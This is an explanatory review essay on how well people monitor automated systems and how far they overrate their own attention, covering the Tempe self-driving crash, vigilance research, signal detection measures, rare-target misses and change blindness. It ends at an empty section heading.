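# Limits of human attention in monitoring automated systems, and why people overestimate their own attention

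## Monitoring an automated system, and how to measure it

Monitoring an automated system means watching a process that a machine controls, to notice and correct the machine's failures. Pilots, power plant workers and air traffic controllers all do some of this work. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, observe that it is becoming more common as technology takes over moment-to-moment activities and leaves people to supervise. Researchers want to know both how many failures people catch and how many they think they catch, because the two numbers can differ, and people who overrate their own watchfulness have little reason to ask for help.

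The job of a safety operator in a self-driving test car is almost entirely monitoring. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, later told the Senate that the system was controlling the car while an operator sat in the driver's seat. She had to watch the road and the system, and take over if the system went wrong. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the road.

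The driving system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the trade magazine ISHN's report on the investigation's findings. Transport Topics, another trade publication, reported from the hearing that the operator looked down 23 times in the final three minutes, the last time for five seconds, starting six seconds before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as a contributing cause. Automation complacency means checking a machine less often than is warranted by how often it fails and how serious a failure would be.

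When a driver steering by hand looks away, the car drifts and the driver finds out within seconds. Steering also keeps the driver's eyes on the road and gives a running sense of how the car responds. The driver loses all of this once the machine steers. The car holds its lane whether or not anyone is looking, and the first 22 of the Tempe operator's glances away from the road did no harm. The person has nothing to do for long stretches and, very occasionally, a second or two in which they need to act.

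### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch for failures and, when one occurs, either call someone more experienced or take over themselves.

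Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Finer skills, such as judging when and how much to correct, fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when he takes the controls. His knowledge of the plant fades as well, since people most easily retrieve what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing when it fails. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that.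 Failures also tend to require unusual actions, which call for more skill and a lighter workload than average, yet the operator has to take them when his skills have faded and his workload has risen.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system well. Citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Psychologists call the fall in detection as a watch goes on the vigilance decrement. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the machine has the job because it does it better and faster than a person, so the person cannot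 check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for approving them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

Her paper is a few pages long and builds its argument on other people's experiments. In one directly relevant experiment, Wickens and Kessel found that operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one, according to Strauch's 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title. Bainbridge reported a more mixed result from Ephrath and Young. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busier cockpit simulator, overall control was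 better with an autopilot. So automation can make a person worse at monitoring and still improve the combined result, at least when there is a lot to do. The half-hour limit also doesn't explain every lapse, since the Tempe operator had been at the wheel for only 19 minutes.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Measuring how well someone monitors a system requires two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures that the person reports. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of normal cases that the person wrongly reports as failures. Neither rate means much alone. For example, someone who reports a failure at every reading has a perfect hit rate, but their reports don't help anyone tell failures from normal cases.

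A monitor may have a low hit rate because failures look too much like normal operation to tell apart, or because the monitor can tell them apart but wants a lot of evidence before reporting a failure. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child scoring 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. Suppose that children with the disorder score higher on average but that the two groups overlap. If the psychologist lowers the cut-off to 8, the diagnosis will catch more children who have the disorder but also mislabel more who do not. To raise the hit rate and lower the false alarm rate together, the psychologist would need a checklist on which the groups overlap less. The same reasoning applies to monitoring,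 where the score is something only the monitor has access to, such as how odd a reading seems.

The theory gives a measure for each cause:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the average signal and the average noise. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell signal from noise. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a signal. It is zero when the observer favours neither answer, positive when the observer is reluctant to report a signal and negative when quick to report one.

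Early in a watch, a monitor might catch 80% of faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of normal readings. Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and c = −(0.84 − 1.64)/2, or about 0.4. If the same monitor catches only 60% of faults later in the watch, we need the later false-alarm rate to tell whether the monitor has become worse at telling faults from normal readings.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
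| Early in the watch | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, with fewer false alarms | 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Later, with as many false alarms as before | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

If false alarms have dropped to 1%, sensitivity is about the same, in fact very slightly higher, and the monitor has only become more reluctant to report. If false alarms have stayed at 5%, sensitivity has fallen. The criterion c also rises a little in this case, because it is measured from the midpoint between signal and noise, which has moved. A supervisor who looked only at the hit rate would see the same decline in both cases.

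Out of 1,000 readings with 10 real faults among them, the monitor early in the watch catches 8 faults and raises about 50 false alarms. With the stricter criterion, the monitor catches 6 and raises about 10, which means two more misses and about 40 fewer false alarms. That might be acceptable in a factory, but it would be terrible in a test car, where a miss can kill a pedestrian. The right criterion depends on how serious each kind of error is, which d′ and c don't measure.

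The right remedy also depends on whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov say this is usually due to a change in response bias, meaning the criterion. Remedies that shift the criterion would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. His colleagues found this disturbing until it emerged that they were partly just applying different criteria. In response, radiologists were told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion first, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion.

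Monitoring tasks can violate the assumptions behind these measures. d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence for signals and the evidence for noise are both normally distributed with the same spread. Researchers need graded ratings to check this, because yes-or-no reports are not enough. Rare events cause a more practical problem, because each one has a large effect on the hit rate. Gartenberg and colleagues had students play air traffic controllers for 40 minutes, watching 1,200 pairs of coloured letters and pressing a key when a pair represented an impending collision. Only 40 pairs did, ten in each ten-minute block, so one extra miss lowers a person's hit rate for a block by ten percentage points. The formula for d′ fails if a monitor catches every fault or never raises a false alarm, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits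 and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of signals and non-signals. Outside the laboratory, a monitor may go a whole shift without encountering a failure, in which case no hit rate can be computed.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who check the outputs of AI systems, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output instead of a light or a blip. Detection of unfairness is harder to score than detection of a collision, because someone must first decide which outputs are unfair.

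### What monitors know about their own performance

Metacognition is a person's knowledge and judgement of their own mental performance. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. One is metacognitive bias, the average gap between how well people think they perform and how well they actually perform. The other is low metacognitive sensitivity, which means that people's confidence from moment to moment is a poor guide to whether they succeeded or failed. Both differ from the criterion c and the sensitivity d′, which concern judgements about the world rather than about oneself.

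Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gets 60% of general knowledge questions right. She says she is 90% sure whenever she is right and 80% sure whenever she is wrong. Her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 percentage points too high. Yet anyone who knew this pattern could use her confidence to tell all her right answers from her wrong ones. A man who also gets 60% right but says he is 60% sure every time has no metacognitive bias. He has no metacognitive sensitivity either, because his confidence is the same whether he is right or wrong.

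If these two monitored a control panel, they would need different help. The woman would turn down a second observer she ought to accept, but she could say which of her judgments most needed checking. The man would know that he misses things but would have no idea when.

A single question about overall ability cannot show why a person's self-rating is wrong. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who rates their memory highly out of ten and then does badly on a test. That person may have been reluctant to give themselves a poor mark, or may be unaware of their own failures. A rating out of ten also has no exact counterpart in test performance. It is better to ask for a percentage, such as the share of faults a person expects to catch, because a researcher can compare it directly with the share the person does catch. The difference between the two measures metacognitive bias. To measure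 metacognitive sensitivity, researchers need confidence ratings on many separate judgements. These are awkward to collect in monitoring, because a person who never notices an event makes no judgement about it to rate, unless the researcher also asks about moments when the person reported nothing.

Measures of metacognition are imperfect even with plenty of confidence ratings. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures by altering a few per cent of the confidence ratings in existing data, lowering them on correct trials and raising them on errors. All 17 scores fell, as they should. But many of the measures depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave inconsistent scores when the same people took the test again. A person monitoring an easy display can therefore appear to have better self-knowledge than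 someone monitoring a hard one, even when only the displays differ.

### The argument in four premises

Worry about people's faith in their own attention rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People who monitor automated systems miss a large share of the rare events they are there to catch.
2. They believe that they miss fewer than they do.
3. This belief leads them, and the designers of the systems, to rely too much on unaided watching.
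4. Suitable supports can narrow the gap between belief and performance, by raising the number of events people catch or by correcting what they believe.

Each premise can fail separately. Monitors might miss a great deal and know it, in which case the problem would be the job, not their view of themselves. They might expect to miss more than they do. Or they might overrate their attention without it making any practical difference. For example, an operator who has no alarm to switch on must rely on unaided watching whatever she believes, and a company may have a person monitor a system because that is cheap or because the law requires it.

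It is hardest to observe how beliefs about human attention affect a system's design. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they assume that human checks will catch its defects. It supports its warnings with cases such as the Tempe crash. Such cases show that unaided monitoring failed, but they seldom show what the designers believed about human attention or whether a more accurate belief would have changed the design.

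Aids for monitors can help less than hoped, even when monitors miss a great deal and wrongly believe they don't. Bainbridge held that an operator who must notice an improbable event quickly needs artificial help, if necessary "alarms on alarms". She also warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse the operator more than it helped.

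## What human monitors miss, and why

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines that showed on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why in 1943, and found that detection fell as a watch went on. Much of the later research on monitoring concerns that fall. But even fresh monitors miss rare things more often than common ones, and they miss large, visible things when they are attending to something else.

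### Mackworth's clock

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in every 20 minutes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that observers on a two-hour watch caught about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour and about 74%, 73% and 72% in the next three.

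The drop in detection was about ten percentage points, and nearly all of it came early. The observers missed 16% of the skips even in the first half-hour, so the length of the watch can explain less than half of the 28% they missed at the end.

A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. Mackworth also had some observers wait for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse than the others until the call came after an hour, urging them to try harder, and then they improved sharply. He told another group to expect more signals whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

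Later experimenters replaced the clock with flashing lights, radar blips and swinging needles. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 such studies. When the signal was static, such as a spot of light, the drop in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The drop was larger when people had to follow something moving, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that few experimenters had properly measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, which is necessary to tell how much of a low detection rate is due to the watch.

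*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual records seldom follow the group curve, with its steep early drop and later plateau. A supervisor therefore cannot use the curve to predict when a particular operator will start to miss things.

### What makes the decline steeper

Detection tends to fall more when events come quickly, when the watcher has to hold a standard in memory, and when the signal is hard to see, and these factors interact. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, describes an experiment that Parasuraman published in 1979. People listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could do by judging each sound alone. Others heard the same tone repeatedly and had to notice when it was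 slightly louder, so they had to remember its usual loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four groups, which suggests that everyone became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group with both the fast rate and the memory task.

See and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority of them. A faster event rate made the losses much larger when people compared brightness or loudness with a remembered standard, but slightly smaller when they compared digits or letters with one.

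Memory load may matter partly because it slows people down. In Gartenberg and colleagues' simulated air traffic task, half the students looked for any mismatch between two letters on the screen, while the other half had to remember that a red "p" with a blue "d" meant a collision. The memory group's performance declined more steeply than the other group's only when the researchers counted slow responses as misses. Eye tracking showed that, over time, students in both groups took longer to look from the first letter to the second, and then longer to respond. This slowing would matter a great deal to the operator of a test car but very little to someone reviewing yesterday's logs.

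### Depletion, wandering thoughts and expectations

According to Gartenberg and colleagues, the dominant explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replenish it. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding, even though the work is dull. Harder discriminations produce steeper declines, as the depletion account predicts, and sleep loss makes the decline worse. The account's weakness is that nobody has identified the resource. Some researchers have proposed glucose, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention.

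A second group of theories attributes the decline to monotony. With so little to do, people start responding automatically or thinking about something else. People report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and making a task more varied or engaging can improve performance. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that people's mental resources stay constant but their control over them weakens, so more and more of those resources go to mind-wandering, which they consider the mind's default. Kurzban and colleagues suggest instead that people continually weigh the task against other things they could be thinking about, usually without being aware of it, and that their attention shifts to those things when nothing happens on the screen.

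The simplest depletion theory has trouble explaining the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, because a message cannot restore a resource that has run out. A defender of the theory can reply that people keep some of the resource in reserve and use it when they have a reason to. Rewards during a watch improve performance, but only briefly. This fits the defender's reply, but it also fits the view that people were choosing where to put their effort all along.

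People may also report fewer signals over time because they are learning how rare signals are. Craig argued in 1978, from 30 published studies, that observers begin by expecting too many signals and gradually bring their number of reports into line with the number of signals. Experimenters may have encouraged this, since Teichner noted that people usually practised with signals at a much higher rate than in the test. Someone who has just seen a signal every few seconds will report doubtful cases at first and then stop, so their hit rate will fall even if their attention hasn't declined.

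### Has sensitivity really fallen?

All three theories can explain why the hit rate falls during a watch, but they predict different underlying changes. If people are running out of the capacity to discriminate, d′ should fall. If they are adjusting their expectations, c should rise. If their thoughts are elsewhere, they should have lapses, when they miss even obvious signals.

For decades, many researchers believed that sensitivity did fall, at least in demanding tasks. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016) that much of this loss was an artefact. When people become more reluctant to report a signal, hits and false alarms should both fall. But in most vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so only hits can fall much. The calculated measure of sensitivity, d′, then drops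 even if people are just as sensitive as before.

Suppose a monitor sees 290 normal readings in each part of a watch and never raises a false alarm. With the correction for zeros described earlier, this counts as half a false alarm in 291 readings, or 0.17%, and z(F) is about −2.9. If the hit rate (left uncorrected) falls from 84% to 69%, d′ appears to fall from 3.9 to 3.4. But the monitor's real d′ could have been about 4 throughout, with a stricter criterion cutting the real false alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.02%. Both rates imply less than one false alarm in 290 readings, so the researcher couldn't detect the change.

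To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named objects. For the other group, some named animals without four legs. These lures were as common as the targets and led people to respond by mistake. When the researchers compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, they found that people became less willing to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

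Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this design was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and that the analysis did not capture how such changes appear in signal detection theory. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature, and think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every kind of monitoring task. But they accept that the artefact exists, and point to a large dataset from Luna and colleagues in which sensitivity seemed to fall only among people whose false alarm rate was already close to zero. This is where a spurious loss should appear if Thomson and colleagues are right.

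A better test is to vary the strength of the signal from faint to obvious and plot how often people report it at each strength, which gives a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report one. Lower sensitivity makes the curve shallower. Lapses of attention lower its top end, because a person who isn't paying attention misses strong signals as well as weak ones. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the curves of 99 young adults at the beginning and end of a visual monitoring task and found all three changes.

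The evidence for the loss of sensitivity has since weakened. An online replication by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only slight evidence of lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found that changes in the criterion and lapses accounted for the decline. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, had the same result.

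The hardest test comes from a later preprint, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. The researchers chose conditions that should reduce sensitivity. Participants' criterion became stricter and they lapsed more often, but the study found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The preprint also reanalyses an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss and traces the apparent loss to a badly specified statistical model.

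So most of the decline probably comes from reluctance and lapses, although Klein and Feltmate are right that these few tasks don't cover every kind of watch. People who can still tell a fault from a normal reading may catch more faults if designers change their expectations or bring their attention back. Making the signal clearer will help less than designers might hope, because people miss clear signals too during a lapse.

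Researchers are less certain how often the decline occurs outside the laboratory. Hancock has argued that experimenters create it by making people keep a pointless watch they would never choose. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection did fall over time. But they also cite a study in which people reading mammograms did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer as they worked. Mammogram readers have a great deal at stake and something new to examine in every image, while an operator watching a stable process may have neither.

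### Rare targets

Even in a short, active search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, rather like a baggage X-ray. Each picture stayed up until the searcher answered. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

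Searchers who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner, and they want more evidence before calling something a target. At the lowest prevalence, people in the experiment often gave up in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. Wolfe and Van Wert later separated these two changes experimentally in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search* (2010). Depending on which change has occurred, a monitor needs to look for longer or report more of what they already see.

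Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times might sometimes press it again before they could stop themselves. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues then ran a harder search with images of packed bags, and the effect remained even when people could correct their answers. So hasty key presses explain many misses in easy searches, but people searching a crowded image do overlook rare targets.

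Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 American airport screeners at the end of their training. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one bag in twenty did. These were new screeners looking at simulated bags, though, and they knew they were being evaluated.

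Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe studied conditions closer to ordinary practice in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The session also differed from the clinic in that the readers knew it was a study and a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for further tests. But the images were identical, so radiologists were able to see at least some of the cancers missed in the clinic.

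For automation, this means that as a machine becomes more reliable and its failures become rarer, its monitor is likely to miss a larger share of them. Greater reliability still reduces the number of undetected failures, but by less than one might expect. If we apply the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to a machine that fails in 10 cases out of 100, 1.6 failures per 100 cases get past the monitor. If the machine fails in only 1 case out of 100, 0.3 get past. A tenfold drop in failures therefore produces about a fivefold drop in undetected failures, whereas a designer who assumed that the monitor would still catch 84% of failures would expect a tenfold drop.

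### Seeing only part of the display

People take in much less of a scene than they think. A sudden change usually catches the eye because it produces a flicker of motion. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, hid that flicker by alternating two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. People took about 11 seconds on average to find a change to a background detail, even though the change was large and they were looking for it. Without the blank screen, they took about a second. The failure to notice such large changes is called change blindness.

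A blink, a glance at a phone or a screen that redraws itself can hide the motion as effectively as Rensink's blank did. When an operator looks down for five seconds and then looks up again, nothing draws her eye to whatever has changed, so she has to find it by searching or by remembering how things looked before. Most people expect to notice such changes much more often than they do.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to report something visible and unexpected while focusing on something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris's *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), people counted basketball passes in a video while a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Across all versions of the experiment, 46% of viewers did not notice the woman or the gorilla.

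Those viewers were amateurs at an unfamiliar task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, gave 24 radiologists a familiar one, searching chest scans for small lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location. None of 25 people without medical training saw the gorilla, so expertise gave the radiologists some protection, but only a little.

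Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, and missing one harms no patient, but many of the failures that matter in monitoring are also unexpected. An operator checking that a car stays in its lane has not been told to look for every other way it might go wrong. Eye tracking, which some driver-monitoring systems use, would not have revealed that those 12 radiologists had missed the gorilla.

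People can also follow only a limited number of moving objects at once. In the standard test, which Pylyshyn and Storm introduced in *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), some of a set of identical objects flash, all of them move around, and the viewer then has to say which ones flashed. People can usually follow about four. In *How Many Objects Can You Track?* (2007), Alvarez and Franconeri showed that the number depends on speed. Their participants could follow up to eight objects when the objects moved slowly, but only one when they moved very fast. A person supervising 20 vehicles has to check most of them in turn, and isn't paying attention to what happens to a vehicle between checks.

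### Do people see what they fail to report?

Most experiments on inattentional blindness rely on a single question at the end, such as whether the person noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone, Egeth and Phillips (2025), in *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness*, pointed out that a person might answer "no" because they were unsure, which would reflect their criterion rather than their sensitivity. They showed some people displays with no unexpected object to measure how often people say "yes" when there was nothing to see. They also asked people who had answered "no" to guess where the object had been, or what colour or shape it was.

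As a group, the people who said they had seen nothing guessed better than chance. They also tended to answer "no" when in doubt. So some of what psychologists have counted as blindness is reluctance to report, and the percentages in the older experiments probably overstate how many people had no information at all about the object.

Being able to guess above chance about something missed is of limited use to a monitor who must act. A driver who could guess better than chance, if asked, whether something had been on the left has still not braked. The hit rate measures what people do, so it is just as low whether the information never registered or was too weak to act on. A group can also guess better than chance even if individuals in it guess very poorly. The finding does matter when choosing a remedy, because some remedies can help only if weak information survives. In that case, a monitor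 might recover some of it by answering a specific question straight away, such as whether anything has just moved on the left, or by being allowed to raise an alarm on a vague suspicion.

### Airline pilots on a routine flight

Most of these experiments used students, or gave professionals something odd to find. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) instead counted how often trained pilots did a normal part of their job, calling out as the plane approached or left an assigned altitude. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a burnt-out landing-gear light that they did not notice the plane descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots responsible for monitoring and requiring that pilot to make these callouts.

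In one study, 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours each monitored two arrivals and one approach to an airport in a full-motion simulator while another airline pilot flew. The monitoring pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one of them made every callout.

The misses did not become more frequent as a flight went on. The flights averaged only 16.5 minutes, too short to test for the half-hour decline Mackworth found, although laboratory declines often appear within 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler attribute the absence of a decline to interruptions, since the pilots spent about a fifth of the time talking on the radio or operating equipment. But pilots also missed more callouts when they were busy. They made 82% of the callouts that came due when they were only monitoring and 42% of those that came due when they were doing something else. Some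 of that gap may not reflect inattention, since a pilot who is answering air traffic control can notice the altitude and still be unable to call it out. Even when they were only monitoring, though, pilots missed nearly one callout in five.

About every two minutes, the experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about, and 36% of the answers were unrelated to the flight. During arrivals, pilots who reported off-task thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots who were on task. During approaches the pattern reversed, with off-task pilots making 92% and on-task pilots 70%. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved their daydreaming for the gaps between altitude changes, which took up more of the time on approaches. On arrivals, a callout was pending at about 69% of the questions. On approaches, 32 of the 38 off-task thoughts fell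 in gaps, but so did 81 of the 110 questions, so the pilots cannot have been timing their thoughts very precisely. The reversal is also based on only 13 callouts that came before an off-task report.

The altitude callouts were frequent and expected, and the pilots knew exactly what to look for, so the experiment cannot show how many rare or unfamiliar failures they would have missed. But it does show that long experience doesn't prevent lapses or stop performance from suffering when pilots do two things at once. The monitoring role itself may have contributed to the lapses. Each pilot also flew some arrivals, and when the plane was at its highest level of automation, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring were both essentially watching the autopilot. Pilots reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time when flying and 41% when monitoring. Casner and Schooler suspect that being assigned to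 monitor makes a pilot feel less involved in the flight.

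## How accurately people judge their own attention

The pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed a quarter of their altitude callouts, and they may not have realised they missed so many. The best-known evidence that people overrate their attention comes from asking them whether they would notice changes that others had failed to see.

### Predicting what one would notice

"Change blindness blindness" is the mistaken belief that one would notice changes that most people miss. In *Change Blindness Blindness: The Metacognitive Error of Overestimating Change-Detection Ability*, Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons (2000) asked students in a large psychology class whether they would have noticed four changes from earlier experiments. In one, a woman's scarf disappeared between two shots of a film. In another, a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions, two people carried a door between them,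 and a different man took the stranger's place. Most students said they would have noticed, even for small changes that hardly anyone had detected. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, summarize the result as a predicted detection rate of 83% for changes that only 11% of the original viewers detected.

In a second experiment, Levin and colleagues tested people one at a time and asked half of them to predict whether somebody else would notice the changes. This half also overestimated how much would be noticed, so vanity is unlikely to be the main cause. A manager who decides whether a control room needs an alarm could make the same error, since they are usually judging someone else's attention. The overestimation persisted when people imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views, and when they watched videos of the changes instead of still pictures.

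Beck and colleagues point out that the error affects what people conclude from seeing nothing. Suppose a man in a waiting room glances up from his magazine and doesn't notice that someone has taken a purse from a chair. If he believes he would have noticed, he may testify that nobody took it. An operator in a control room can make the same mistake. Suppose a warning light comes on in 10% of shifts, and she saw no light during hers. If she would notice the light 83% of the time, the chance that it came on anyway is about 2%. If she would notice it only 11% of the time, the chance is about 9%, barely lower than the original 10%.

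The gap between the share of people who said they would notice (83%) and the share who noticed (11%) exaggerates how wrong people's beliefs are, though, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure someone is. If everyone in a class thought they had a 60% chance of noticing, everyone would say yes, and the class would seem to expect 100% detection. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who said yes thought their chance was barely above half, and everyone who said no thought it was zero, the average would be about 42%, nearly four times the share who noticed.

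A more serious weakness is that people making these predictions already know what the change is. In Beck and colleagues' experiments, participants read a sentence such as "the clock is going to change into a picture" and then saw the scene with an arrow in it. To predict well, they had to imagine not knowing what they had just read. They also had no experience of the task and faced no consequences for being wrong. They misjudged an imaginary situation, and someone who has just spent an hour at a real display might judge their attention during that hour much more accurately.

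### Lab and life

Beck and colleagues tested whether people understand how much looking for a change helps them notice it. Students saw a photograph of a room or a dinner table for two seconds, then a blank screen for a fifth of a second, then the same scene with one object replaced. Some knew to expect changes, while others were searching the scene for a pair of glasses and heard about the change only afterwards. The students searching for glasses missed more changes, particularly in crowded scenes. But people who only made predictions expected both groups to do equally well, however many objects there were.

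People detect likely changes, such as a lamp going from off to on, more often than unlikely ones, such as a blue lamp turning into a green one. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people predicted that they would detect both kinds equally well. So people can be wrong about which changes they will miss as well as how many.

Smilek, Eastwood and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive errors in change detection*, objected that these results may reflect the laboratory task more than people's understanding of their own attention. Hardly anyone has seen photographs in which objects swap places during a blank. When Smilek and colleagues' questionnaires asked about familiar situations such as driving, people were well aware that intending to look for changes helps, and that it helps most in complex scenes. Beck and colleagues disputed this, and *Metacognition and change detection* (2008)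 then reported two more experiments that supported the objection.

When Beck and colleagues emphasised the difference between looking for changes and happening upon them, people's predictions became less inaccurate. This suggests how both sides could be right, since people may know that attention matters but forget to use that knowledge when they picture a scene. Still, knowing that attention matters is different from knowing how much one sees. A driver can be sure that watching the road helps and still overestimate how much of it she takes in while glancing at her phone. The questionnaires asked whether people know that attention matters, so they weaken the claim that people have a naive idea of vision more than the claim that people overestimate how much they see.

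Smilek and colleagues' objection gives a reason not to apply the 83% figure to control rooms. An operator knows her own display much better than Beck's students knew those photographs. The questionnaires cannot show whether this familiarity makes her judgement more accurate or only more confident.

### Judging a task just completed

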